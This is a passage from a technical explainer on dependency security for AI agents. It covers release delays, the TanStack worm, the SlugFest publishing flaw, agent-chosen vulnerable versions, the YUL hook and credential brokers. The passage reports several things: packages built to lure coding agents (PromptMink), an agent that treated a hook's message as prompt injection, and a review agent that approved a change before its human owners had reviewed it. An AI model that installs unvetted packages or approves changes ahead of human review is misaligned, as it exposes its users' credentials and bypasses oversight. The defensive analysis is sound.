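| 1 hour 43 minutes | TanStack has marked all the versions as deprecated | |
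| 4 hours 52 minutes | GitHub publishes the advisory | |
| 24 hours | The delay ends, long after the public warning | The project can install the fix |

The delay would have prevented triage-agent from installing the malicious TanStack versions. Without it, a fresh dependency resolution could have installed the malware for hours after its discovery, because deprecating a version only adds a warning. Devtake explains that npm's rules also prevented TanStack from withdrawing versions that other packages already depended on.

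In the html-parser case, the delay leaves the agent exposed for more than 23 hours after the flaw becomes public. A seven-day delay would leave it exposed for almost a week. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a team whose one-day delay blocked an urgent fix.

### Letting an urgent fix through

An override doesn't bypass a release delay. If triage-agent has an override that requires html-parser 0.10.0 and that version is two hours old, npm finds no version that satisfies both settings and stops with an error. According to npm's *Config* page, `npm audit fix` instead keeps the vulnerable version, warns that the delay blocked the fix, and exits with an error code that an automated build can detect.

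The remedy is to exempt the one package:

```
min-release-age=1
min-release-age-exclude[]=html-parser
```

npm still applies the delay to html-parser's own dependencies. But the exemption covers every future version of html-parser, including a malicious one, so the override should name exactly 0.10.0 and the developers should delete the exemption once the fix is a day old. pnpm's exemption list also accepts a single version, such as `html-parser@0.10.0`, which avoids the problem. In uv, the option `--exclude-newer-package` sets a different cutoff for one package. Developers may not realise they need it, since one Hacker News user found that uv reported a version inside the delay as nonexistent.

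An emergency override after a malicious release doesn't usually need an exemption, because it selects an older version. For most of the affected TanStack packages, the last good version dated from 15 March, almost two months before the attack.

pnpm's default delay is less strict than it appears. *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, a copy of pnpm's release notes, describes what happens when a fresh resolution selects a version that is too new, presumably because no older one fits. Under the built-in default, pnpm installs it anyway, adds it to the project's exemption list and prints a message. If a developer writes `minimumReleaseAge: 1440` in the settings file, the length of the delay is the same but pnpm becomes strict. It then asks for approval at a developer's terminal and stops with an error on a build server.

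The looser default works well for urgent fixes made through overrides, since an exact override rules out every older version. It still protects most ordinary version ranges, because an older version usually satisfies them. A team that wants a firm guarantee has to set the delay explicitly.

pnpm 11.1.3 also rechecks the versions in an existing lockfile before downloading anything. Suppose a colleague with an older pnpm updated triage-agent's lockfile on the evening of 11 May and picked up a malicious TanStack version. A build server with this check would have rejected the lockfile until the following evening. Teams can turn the check off with pnpm's `trustLockfile` setting.

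The same check can interrupt routine work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that failed because Dependabot had proposed a lockfile with a version of caniuse-lite less than a day old. This package is a transitive dependency with new releases almost every day. It is better to give the update bot the same delay. Renovate, another update bot, passes a cutoff date to npm when it generates a lockfile, so the delay also covers transitive packages, according to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*.

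One objection to release delays is that if every project waited a day, malicious releases would go unnoticed for a day longer. This is partly right. The LiteLLM malware came to light in March because it crashed a user's machine, but outside researchers found the TanStack attack without waiting for victims to report it. A delay also can't help with malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay lasts. A 2020 study cited by He and colleagues found that malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be reported and removed. Recent attacks on popular packages have been much shorter, and a one-day delay would have protected against both LiteLLM attacks and the TanStack attack.

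### Trusted publishing and provenance

Lockfiles and delays work without any information about who published a version. Registries also offer ways to check this. Traditionally, a maintainer uploads releases with a long-lived token, and anyone who steals the token can upload too, as in the first LiteLLM attack. Trusted publishing does away with the stored token. With GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, it works like this:

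1. The maintainers tell npm or PyPI which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, it asks GitHub for a signed identity token (an OIDC token) that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The registry checks the identity against the maintainers' settings and returns a publishing token that is valid for a short time.
4. The workflow uploads the release with that token.

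The build system can also produce provenance, a signed public record of the repository, commit and workflow used to build a package file. SLSA, a security framework for software builds, grades these records by how hard they are to forge. `npm audit signatures` verifies these records for the packages in a project.

Provenance is useful against an attacker who has stolen a token but can't run the project's build. If a new release lacks the provenance that earlier ones had, the way it was published has changed. pnpm's `trustPolicy: no-downgrade` setting rejects a version with weaker evidence of origin than earlier releases had.

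### The TanStack compromise

TanStack used trusted publishing, and the attackers stole no npm token. They got their code into TanStack's own release process instead. OSV describes a chain of three known weaknesses:

1. The attackers proposed a change from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own control. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from the fork with access that it should have kept for trusted changes.
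2. That code put malicious files in the build cache, which the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, it loaded the cache and executed the attackers' code, which read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish.

Devtake reports that the payload broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. The malicious code could still publish without that step because it already had the identity token. Within about six minutes, the attackers had published 84 versions, two for each of the 42 packages.

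All of this happened inside TanStack's own build system, so the malicious versions carried valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level. In a report by The Hacker News, the StepSecurity researcher Ashish Kurmi calls it the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. The provenance correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's workflow, but provenance doesn't show whether a build's output is safe. `npm audit signatures` would have approved these versions, and pnpm's trust policy would probably have accepted them too, since their evidence of origin was as strong as that of earlier versions.

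Accounts differ on whether tighter settings would have stopped the attack. Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that TanStack had granted publishing rights to the whole repository instead of one protected branch and workflow file, which let an unauthorised run request a token. According to OSV, the attackers' code ran inside the legitimate release workflow. If so, narrower rights alone wouldn't have been enough, because the attackers had hijacked the workflow that had permission to publish.

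The package files of each malicious version did contain a clue, an optional dependency called @tanstack/setup that pointed to a commit on GitHub instead of a package in the registry. npm fetched the commit and ran its script, which started the malware and was designed to fail afterwards. Because the dependency was optional, npm then discarded it and left no trace in the installation folder. pnpm 11 already blocked transitive dependencies of this kind by default, according to pnpm. npm 12 has since stopped fetching Git dependencies and running install scripts by default, as described in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

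Deleting the installed packages didn't clean an infected machine, because the malware had also added itself to Claude Code and the editor VS Code and ran again whenever a developer opened either program. It also created an npm token. If the developer revoked the token, a script on the machine would delete their home folder. Developers therefore had to disconnect and copy an infected machine before revoking anything.

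### How the attack reached agent packages

The malware used the credentials it found to publish infected versions of other packages, and the security company OX Security counted more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI. An agent might use several of them directly. Version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python client for Mistral AI's models, contained a credential stealer. So did version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, which checks model inputs and outputs. The malicious code in guardrails-ai ran as soon as a program imported the package. OX Security also listed an MCP server called @squawk/mcp.

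Kurmi's finding about valid provenance applies to the npm packages. The Mistral case seems to have started differently, since Mistral said its investigation pointed to an affected developer's device. The worm searched infected machines for npm tokens that could bypass two-factor authentication, so trusted publishing protects a package only if its maintainers also remove the older ways of publishing it.

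The attack reached other companies through their own builds. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* dates the start of the company's breach to 11 May, the day of the attack. An outside investigation found no evidence that the intruders had altered code in the company's public or production repositories.

Afterwards, TanStack removed the unsafe workflow patterns, cleared its caches and pinned the third-party build steps it uses to exact commits, according to InfoQ (2026). npm has also added a command, `npm stage`, that uploads a release without making it available, so that a maintainer can inspect it first and reject it if needed. If a workflow only has permission to stage releases, an attacker who hijacks it still needs a person to approve the release.

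### The npm publishing flaw of October 2026

Attackers can also exploit trusted publishing without touching a project's workflow if the registry misidentifies the repository. The company Bloom Security found such a flaw in npm and named it SlugFest. npm recognised a trusted repository by its name instead of the permanent ID that GitHub assigns to it, as Adebayo (2026) explains in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*.

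The difference matters because GitHub names can pass to new owners. Suppose the maintainers of html-parser had moved their code to a new GitHub account and given up the old account name, but npm still trusted the old address. An attacker who registered that name could presumably have created a matching repository and workflow, then published releases to npm without stealing any credentials. The provenance would also have looked right to anyone who compared only the repository's name.

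Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to this attack, with over 10 million downloads in total. That is a small share of npm's traffic, which He and colleagues put at around 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so most of these packages must be little used. But a little-used package can still be deep in an agent's dependency tree, where the agent's developers would have no reason to check who controls the package's repository.

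GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Users could not have corrected npm's check themselves, but an existing lockfile would have kept a hijacked release out until the next update. A release delay would have given people some time to notice that the package had a new owner.

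## When coding agents choose versions and write overrides

Developers now leave many dependency changes to coding agents, programs such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in which a language model edits a project's files and runs commands. An agent can choose a package and its version, write an override, and install the result before anyone reviews the change.

### How a coding agent changes a dependency

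Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make triage-agent read HTML attachments, without naming a package. The work might go like this:

1. The model decides that the task needs a parser and recalls html-parser from its training data.
2. The agent either runs `npm install html-parser`, which fetches the newest release, or types a line such as `"html-parser": "^0.8.0"` into package.json from memory.
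3. The package manager installs the package with its dependencies, and the agent runs the code.
4. If the installation or a test fails, or a scanner reports an alert, the model reads the message and edits the configuration again.
5. Once the errors are gone, the agent shows the developer the change or opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

Typing a version from memory is risky because the version may have received a security advisory after the model's training data ended, and the range ^0.8.0 excludes the fix in 0.10.0. Review also comes late, because maintainers first see the change in step 5, but the package's code can run in step 3. If a malicious package has already copied credentials by then, rejecting the pull request won't undo the theft.

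Agents are most likely to write overrides in step 4, because an override can make a resolution error or alert disappear immediately, while upgrading the parent takes longer and may cause new errors.

### Known-vulnerable versions in pull requests

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents and people. It covers 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests in 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Five coding agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests, and people wrote 6,618. The researchers compared each project's dependency files before and after a change, then looked up every added or updated version in a vulnerability database. They counted only flaws already public at the time of the pull request.

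| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions chosen, in additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46 percent) | 659 (1.64 percent) |
| Of these, fixable only by a major upgrade | 340 (36.8 percent) | 85 (12.9 percent) |
| Vulnerable dependencies removed or updated | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

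Agents chose a vulnerable version about eight more times per thousand choices than people did. If they had done so at the same rate as people, they would have chosen about 617 vulnerable versions instead of 924, and their work would have removed 209 more vulnerable dependencies than it added, still far short of the 1,316 for people. The gap in the last row is mostly because people fixed more old flaws.

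Some of those fixes may have been accidental. Removing a vulnerable package counts as a fix whatever the reason, and removals made up 37 percent of the changes by people and 29.5 percent of those by agents. Developers may also have given agents less security work. For this reason, the researchers treat the figures for people as context rather than as part of a controlled test.

The upgrade figures are harder to explain by the choice of tasks. When an agent picks a version from an old major series, developers have to make a breaking change to get the fix. Recalling versions from training data would produce this pattern, though the study didn't record where the agents got them. A patched version existed for 87 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices, so checking advisories could have led them to a patched version in most cases. However, 23.3 percent of the vulnerabilities people introduced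 were critical, compared with 12 percent of those introduced by agents.

The study covers only the dependencies that projects declare directly, so it can't show how agents affect the rest of the dependency tree. It also counts proposed changes, some of which maintainers will have rejected.

### How often agents add packages

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) found new dependencies in only 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests, or 1.3 percent. This figure makes the problem look much smaller, but the two studies count different things in the same collection, AIDev-pop.

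Twist and Zhang count pull requests that add a package, while Singla and colleagues count every addition, update and removal. A single pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of packages. Twist and Zhang also cover only four languages, counting TypeScript and JavaScript as one, while the larger study by Singla and colleagues covers seven package ecosystems.

These differences don't fully explain the gap between the results. The 345 pull requests in Twist and Zhang's study added 2,128 dependencies, while Singla and colleagues found about 24,000 additions, which were 45 percent of the agents' changes. The missing languages can't account for most of the gap, because npm supplies 71.8 percent of all the changes that Singla and colleagues found, and both studies read package.json files. Yet Twist and Zhang found that only nine of 7,480 TypeScript or JavaScript pull requests added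 a dependency.

The extraction methods are a more likely cause. Singla and colleagues reconstructed each file as it was before and after the change, while Twist and Zhang searched the added lines for text patterns. If an agent moved a package from one file to another, the first method might count a removal and an addition. Neither total is a reliable estimate of how often agents add packages.

Twist and Zhang also found that 75 percent of the new dependencies specified a version, which they regard as good practice. Specifying a version avoids an open-ended requirement, but that version can still be old or vulnerable. Their data snapshot is from November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

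### Stale versions and how YUL blocks them

In a more recent experiment on current models, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, prepared 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems. Each task describes a feature without mentioning a package. One asks for a script that does heavy matrix computations, which an agent might write with or without the NumPy package.

The researchers ran each task three times with each of two coding agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They called a version stale if the agent's declaration excluded the latest release. They left out runs in which the agent didn't use the expected package, including most npm runs.

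| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29 percent) | 54 of 139 (39 percent) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions. No package manager command looks up the current version of a build step, so both models wrote old versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest was v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the share of stale versions falls to 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek.

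For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands such as `npm install` and `uv add`, which look up the newest release. This is encouraging for agent developers, who work mainly in those two ecosystems, but 17 npm runs are too few to rule out the problem. In Maven, Opus checked the registry before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in 14. Checking didn't always help. In one run, DeepSeek saw that the latest version of a database connector was 26.7.0 and still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

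YUL itself works through a hook, a program that the coding agent's software runs at a fixed point, in this case just before it writes a file or executes a command. Suppose the model is about to write this requirements.txt:

```
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

YUL looks up each package in the registry. It rejects the first line because NumPy's latest release is 2.5.4, the second because the range excludes pandas 3.0.6, and the third because PyPI has no package called numpyfast. The file isn't written, and the model gets a message that lists the current versions and asks it to replace the package that doesn't exist. The model then tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt the same way. A range such as `pandas>=2` passes because it allows the latest release.

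With YUL installed, agents moved to the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs with Opus (93 percent) and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek (96 percent). Two of the other three Opus runs used a form of Cargo declaration that YUL couldn't read. In the third, the agent kept an older version for compatibility, which may have been the right choice. Both models sometimes chose old releases deliberately, for example because newer ones needed a later version of Go than the machine had.

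In its two failures, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a prompt injection. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and OpenCode presented the message as an ordinary tool error without naming YUL. Claude Code instructs its model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, and Opus followed YUL's messages without raising this suspicion.

The experiment measured how recent the versions were. It didn't count how many of the stale ones had known flaws, so the 93 and 96 percent figures are not reductions in vulnerabilities.

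### The latest release or a slightly older one

YUL's rule conflicts with the case for release delays. If an agent had typed `litellm==1.82.6` while the malicious 1.82.8 was the newest release on PyPI, YUL would have rejected the safe version and directed the model to the malicious one.

Sharma and colleagues mention delays only as a reason projects stay on old versions longer. They don't weigh the risk that the latest release is malicious. They describe another hook, by Bagmar and Saraf, that rejects `pip install` commands naming misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It accepts an older release if that release has no known flaw. It caught 10 of its designers' 11 attack scenarios.

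The possible rules give different answers for LiteLLM and for html-parser, which the coding agent is adding to triage-agent as a direct dependency:

| Rule | LiteLLM at 11:00 UTC on 24 March | html-parser, two hours after its fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest release only | The malicious 1.82.8 | The fixed 0.10.0 |
| Newest release at least a day old | 1.82.6 or earlier | The flawed 0.9.5 |
| Any release without a known flaw | 1.82.8 is allowed, since no advisory exists yet | 0.10.0, once the advisory is out |
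| At least a day old, unless an advisory calls for a newer release | 1.82.6 or earlier | 0.10.0, once the advisory is out |

The last rule is the best default for a coding agent. YUL's design could probably enforce it, since the hook already queries the registry and would also need only release dates and advisories. Combining YUL's current rule with a strict release delay would leave the agent with no version to install, because the package manager would reject the only one YUL accepts.

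YUL's advice is stronger for GitHub Actions, where it replaces a tag such as `v4` with the identifier of an exact commit. TeamPCP redirected Trivy's tags, which an attacker can't do to a commit identifier.

### An override for brace-expansion

Pull request 754 in MongoDB's mongodb-js/devtools-shared repository is an example of an agent-written override. It overrides brace-expansion, a package that turns a pattern such as `{a,b}` into a list of strings. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45149* (2026) describes a flaw in versions from 5.0.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.6. Even if a program asked for only ten results from `{1..10000000}`, the package would build the full list first, using about 505 megabytes of memory.

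An automated account opened the pull request, with GitHub Copilot credited as co-author. As GitHub's *[agent] chore(deps): pin brace-expansion to 5.0.6 (GHSA-jxxr-4gwj-5jf2)* describes, the change adds an override for the whole tree:

```json
"overrides": {
  "brace-expansion": "5.0.6"
}
```

The agent then regenerated the lockfile with npm, without installing anything. The override updated most copies, but one nested under the workspace package sbom-tools stayed on the old version. According to the description, this is known npm behaviour with overrides in workspaces. The agent edited that lockfile entry directly.

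According to the description, an override is appropriate because no direct dependency has released a version that brings in 5.0.6. But it also lists ^5.0.5 as the range accepted by the packages around the nested copy, which already includes 5.0.6. An ordinary lockfile update should have been enough for that copy, without a new release of any parent. The same is probably true of the other affected copies, unless one of their parents required an exact version.

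The override is also too broad. It forces version 5 on every package that uses brace-expansion, including any that require version 1 or 2. Older versions might have needed a fix too. In *Bug#1138576*, Salvatore asked Debian's JavaScript maintainers whether the flaw went back at least to version 3. But the remedy for an older series is a patched release in that series, if one exists.

The exact version was soon out of date. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14257* (2026), published on 23 July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another memory flaw in every release through 5.0.7. OSV's *CVE-2026-69152* reports that attackers could bypass the fix for that flaw too, and lists 5.0.9 as the repaired version in the 5.x series. If the maintainers merged the override and never changed it, it would have kept the project on 5.0.6 through both flaws, while the packages' own ranges would have allowed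 5.0.9. The later flaw is also fixed in the older series, in 1.1.18, 2.1.4 and 3.0.6.

If the developers did need an override, this one would have been safer:

```json
"overrides": {
  "brace-expansion@5": "^5.0.6"
}
```

It leaves other major versions alone and lets later lockfile updates bring in new fixes. The developers would still have to check the nested copy with `npm explain brace-expansion`.

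### Advice without a reminder

Kapoor, the maintainer of CVE Lite CLI, has observed that AI assistants advise developers to add overrides but never tell them to recheck those overrides. Pull request 754 fits this description. It records the advisory and the reason for the override, which is more than many developers do, but not when to remove it. Kapoor's observation isn't a measured rate, and scans of finished projects can't easily test it, because a forgotten override looks the same whoever suggested it.

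The pattern is plausible because an assistant's task usually ends when the alert clears, and the project contains no reminder to review the rule in the next session unless someone has written one.

Agents can also choose fixes that need no reminder because they leave no override to maintain. In May 2026, AakashHotchandani (2026) and Claude Opus 4.7 fixed a similar flaw in the braces package by editing only the lockfile. They moved braces from 3.0.2 to 3.0.3, updated the one dependency that the new version required, and confirmed that `npm ci` installed both. An automated review agent then approved the change as low risk before the code owners had reviewed it.

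A conventional tool can warn an agent when an override is risky. A script in Microsoft's TypeAgent project examined a flaw in js-yaml, a package that reads configuration files. The latest version of gray-matter, the parent package that depends on js-yaml, still required js-yaml 3, but the fix was in 4.2.0. The script listed an override as the available action but rated the risk high because the override crossed a major version and could break gray-matter.

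Developers can put the order of remedies into the instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session:

```
Before writing an override, try updating the package and its parent.
Limit an override to the affected major version.
Record the advisory, the owner and the condition for removal.
Ask before adding a package that the project doesn't already use.
```

A model may ignore such instructions, so the project also needs checks that run regardless. CVE Lite CLI is suitable because it works locally and finishes in seconds, according to Help Net Security. It can run before each commit and prints the exact command for a fix, which an agent can execute. In Kapoor's test on OWASP Juice Shop, two rounds of fixes reduced the findings from 39 to 18. An agent is most likely to use an override for the remaining 18, and a person should review those.

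### Invented package names

Models also recommend packages that don't exist, like numpyfast. An attacker can register a package under a name that models often invent and wait for agents to install it. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spracklen and others, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that at least 5.2 percent of the recommended packages didn't exist. Those models are now old, and the YUL paper gives no invention rate for its own runs, so 5.2 percent shouldn't be taken as current.

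A registry check blocks these package names only while they are unregistered. In one test, the YUL researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the edit. Once an attacker registers the name, the same check finds the malicious package and allows it.

### PromptMink

A real package can be just as dangerous if attackers have written it to appeal to a coding agent. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. One of the projects affected was openpaw-graveyard, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. A commit of 28 February 2026, with Claude Opus credited as co-author, added the dependency:

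```
openpaw-graveyard
└── @solana-launchpad/sdk    (bait: no malicious code of its own)
    └── @validate-sdk/v2     (payload: steals secrets)
```

The bait package offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects, and its other dependencies included popular packages such as axios. The payload package was disguised as a tool for checking data. Its early versions searched the project's folders for .env and .json files, where developers often keep keys, and sent them to the attackers. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to the machine and copied whole projects.

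The attackers kept the payload in a separate package from the bait, so the bait kept its reputation when npm removed a payload. On 7 October 2025, npm took down an earlier payload, @hash-validator/v2. The attackers republished its code that day under the name @validate-sdk/v2, with the same version number, then released a new version of the bait that depended on it. ReversingLabs found 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

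Most of the defences described so far would have failed here. Both packages existed, so they would have passed an existence check. The payload package had been on npm for almost five months when the commit added the bait, so a one-week delay on new releases would at best have selected an older malicious version. An override would not have helped, because no version was safe. The remedy was to remove the bait, since deleting the payload from the dependency tree would have worked only until the bait switched to another payload. A check against a malware database could have caught the payload before the commit, because ReversingLabs had been detecting it since October. ReversingLabs sells this kind of scanning, but the dates support its argument.

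Pezo believes the campaign was aimed at coding agents, because the packages' instruction files advertise at length how well the packages work. The evidence that it fooled agents more often than people is weak. Pezo's two examples are the trading agent and a bot that described using the bait package in a post on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. A co-author label also doesn't show whether the model or the person chose the package, and labels can be false. Panther, another security company, found that attackers in a related campaign had forged commit authors' names.

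The effect on openpaw-graveyard is the same whether a person or a coding agent chose the package. The payload ran where it could read the credentials the trading agent needed to access its owner's cryptocurrency wallet.

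## Limiting what a compromised dependency can do

Lockfiles, release delays and overrides won't keep out every malicious package, so developers also have to limit what a package can reach once it is running. In an ordinary Python or Node.js program, a package can reach everything the program can. The PromptMink payload, for example, ran with the same permissions as the rest of the trading agent.

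### One process, one set of permissions

An operating system gives permissions to a process, which is a running program, and not to the separate packages inside it. Suppose triage-agent gets its keys through environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. The model client reads its key with one line:

```js
const key = process.env.MODEL_API_KEY;
```

html-parser has no use for this key, but a malicious version could run the same line or copy every variable at once. It could also read any file that the agent's user account can read, and connect to any server. Security engineers call this ambient authority, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) cites it as a key risk in agents.

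Permission settings in the language runtime don't fully contain a compromised dependency. Node.js can restrict a process's access to files and other resources, but Node.js' *Permissions* describes this as a "seat belt" for trusted code that does not protect against malicious code. Deno, another runtime, denies access to files, the network and environment variables until the developer allows it. But according to Deno's documentation, all code on the same thread has the same privileges, so if the model client is allowed to read the key, html-parser is too.

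A tool needs a different user account, a container or a virtual machine, because moving it into a second process doesn't isolate it enough. Locally installed MCP servers run under the user's identity and inherit the file system and the environment, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026). Even if the keys are removed from a server's own environment, the server can still get them from another process that has them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that under all three, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user.

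Environment variables are nevertheless the usual place for keys. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* examined more than 5,000 open-source MCP servers and found that about 88 percent need credentials and that 79 percent of API keys are passed through environment variables.

### When package code runs

Malicious code in a package can run at three moments, and each needs a different control.

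| Moment | What starts the code | Example from 2026 | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installation | The package manager runs a script | TanStack | Block install scripts |
| Program start | Python reads a startup file, or the program imports the package | LiteLLM, guardrails-ai | Keep credentials out of the process |
| Use | The agent calls a function in the package | MemOS | Isolate the tool and restrict its network access |

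Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling C code or downloading a browser. Until July 2026, npm ran them automatically for every package in the dependency tree. npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts, Git dependencies and dependencies downloaded from other web addresses unless the developer allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). pnpm had already stopped running dependencies' scripts in January 2025, as Robert confirmed from the registry's dates.

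npm 12 also blocks a less obvious kind of script. If a package contains a file called binding.gyp, npm normally compiles it, even if package.json lists no script. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that attackers had used this file to run code without alerting scanners that check only the listed scripts. The Git restriction closes another gap. A Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the Git program itself, which let it run code even when the user had turned scripts off, as GitHub explains.

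When npm 12 meets an unapproved script, it skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. A package that needed compiling, such as the database package better-sqlite3, then fails when the agent tries to load it. Developers can list the blocked scripts and approve the ones they need:

```
npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending
npm approve-scripts better-sqlite3
```

npm records the decision in package.json. On a build server, the `strict-allow-scripts` setting turns an unapproved script into an error.

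Approving a package by name also covers its future versions, so a compromised update can run its script. So would a compromised version forced by an override, if the package is already approved. *npm v12's Biggest Security Change*, from JFrog, recommends combining approval with an exact version. *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits*, from Checkmarx, warns that developers who tire of the prompts may run `npm approve-scripts --all`, which approves everything without showing what the scripts do.

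### What blocking install scripts prevents

Shortly before npm 12 came out, JFrog estimated that the new version would block the methods used in about 53 percent of the malicious npm attacks it had seen over the previous year. Install scripts accounted for 46 percent of all the attacks, while Git dependencies and dependencies from other web addresses accounted for about 3.5 percent each.

Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer since late 2025 has run at installation, which sounds more favourable. The two claims may cover different attacks, since Gooding is describing the well-known campaigns, while JFrog's figure appears to include packages that few people installed.

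In one of those campaigns, on 17 June 2026, attackers compromised 57 packages from Mastra, a JavaScript framework for building agents. They had published easy-day-js, a harmless imitation of the date library dayjs, and made Mastra packages depend on it with the version range ^1.11.21. The next day they released version 1.11.22 with a malicious install script, and new installations picked it up because it fell within that range. npm 12, released three weeks later, would have skipped that script.

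The 53 percent figure describes past attacks, and attackers can adapt. Checkmarx shows how an attacker can move a malicious command from the install script to the top level of the package's code, where it runs as soon as a program imports the package. In April 2026 the package @kindo/selfbot used both methods, so blocking its install script would only have delayed the theft until a program imported the package.

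In Python, too, blocking code during installation doesn't block code that runs later. When pip installs a package from source, it can run the package's build code. The `--only-binary :all:` option prevents this by accepting only prebuilt packages, which pip installs without running their code. It wouldn't have stopped the LiteLLM malware, which ran from a `.pth` file the next time Python started.

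*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed replacing the executable lines in .pth files with .start files, which name a function inside an installed package. The change begins with Python 3.15, and Python 3.18 will be the first version to ignore the old lines, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*. Reviewers and scanners can examine a named function more easily than a line of arbitrary code, but Python still runs the function every time it starts. In its notice accepting *PEP 829*, the Python Steering Council asked Warsaw to state that the overall threat from a malicious installed package is unchanged.

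Until then, developers can search for .pth files with executable lines. The search command in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* starts Python to find the right folder, which would run any malicious startup file there. This one doesn't start Python:

```
find / -name "*.pth" -exec grep -lE '^import[[:space:]]' {} + 2>/dev/null
```

Some legitimate packages use these lines too, so a match needs a closer look.

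### Separate tools and a credential broker

For code that runs at program start or during use, the protection has to come from outside the process. triage-agent's developers could move web-tools and html-parser into a container, which has its own view of files, processes and the network:

```
docker network create --internal tools-only
docker run --rm -i --read-only --network tools-only page-reader
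```

Docker doesn't copy the host's environment variables into a container, so the page reader starts without the agent's keys. The internal network has no route to the internet, so the developers attach a proxy that forwards requests only to permitted sites.

A container still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, provides a stronger boundary. Wang and Zheng (2026) object in *Sandlock* that both add start-up time and images to maintain. Their tool instead restricts an ordinary Linux process with rules for files, network connections and individual web requests.

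Some tools need credentials, such as ticket-server, which has to log in to the ticket system. Its token should allow only what the agent needs, such as reading and commenting on tickets, and should expire quickly. A one-hour limit keeps a thief from using the token later that day, but it doesn't stop malware from using it immediately. Such tokens usually come from OAuth, a login standard, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services don't support it. Only 8.5 percent of the servers in Astrix's study used OAuth, while 53 percent relied on long-lived keys.

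A credential broker keeps even a long-lived key out of the agent's process. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes one for agents in microVMs:

1. The agent's virtual machine holds a placeholder instead of the key.
2. The agent sends a request containing the placeholder, which passes through a proxy on the host.
3. If the request is going to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified header.
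4. The proxy blocks the placeholder or the key if either appears anywhere else in the traffic it reads.
5. It removes the key from the response, in case the service repeats it.

Malware that copies the environment gets only the placeholder, which is useless outside this system. This method suits web requests. For a mailbox that uses an ordinary mail password, the developers could write a small program that fetches the messages and passes on only their text.

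A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse. While malicious code runs in the agent's process, it can send requests through the broker as the agent does. Spending caps and limits on allowed operations reduce the damage. The broker itself should have very few dependencies, because it holds all the keys and would be as attractive a target as LiteLLM.

### The same malicious parser in two agents

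Suppose an attacker publishes html-parser 0.10.4, which sends environment variables and credential files to the attacker's server. Two companies run triage-agent, and both install this version.

The first company runs the agent as one process with every key in its environment and no network restrictions. The second divides it up:

| Program | Credentials | Permitted connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
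| Agent loop and model-client | Placeholder | Broker |
| Page reader, with web-tools and html-parser | None | The company's help site and two suppliers' sites |
| ticket-server | Placeholder | Broker |
| Broker | All the real keys | Model provider, mail server, ticket system and cloud provider |

The malicious parser has very different results:

| What the attacker wants | First company | Second company |
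| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider's key | Stolen | Safe in the broker |
| Mailbox password, ticket token and cloud login | Stolen | Safe in the broker |
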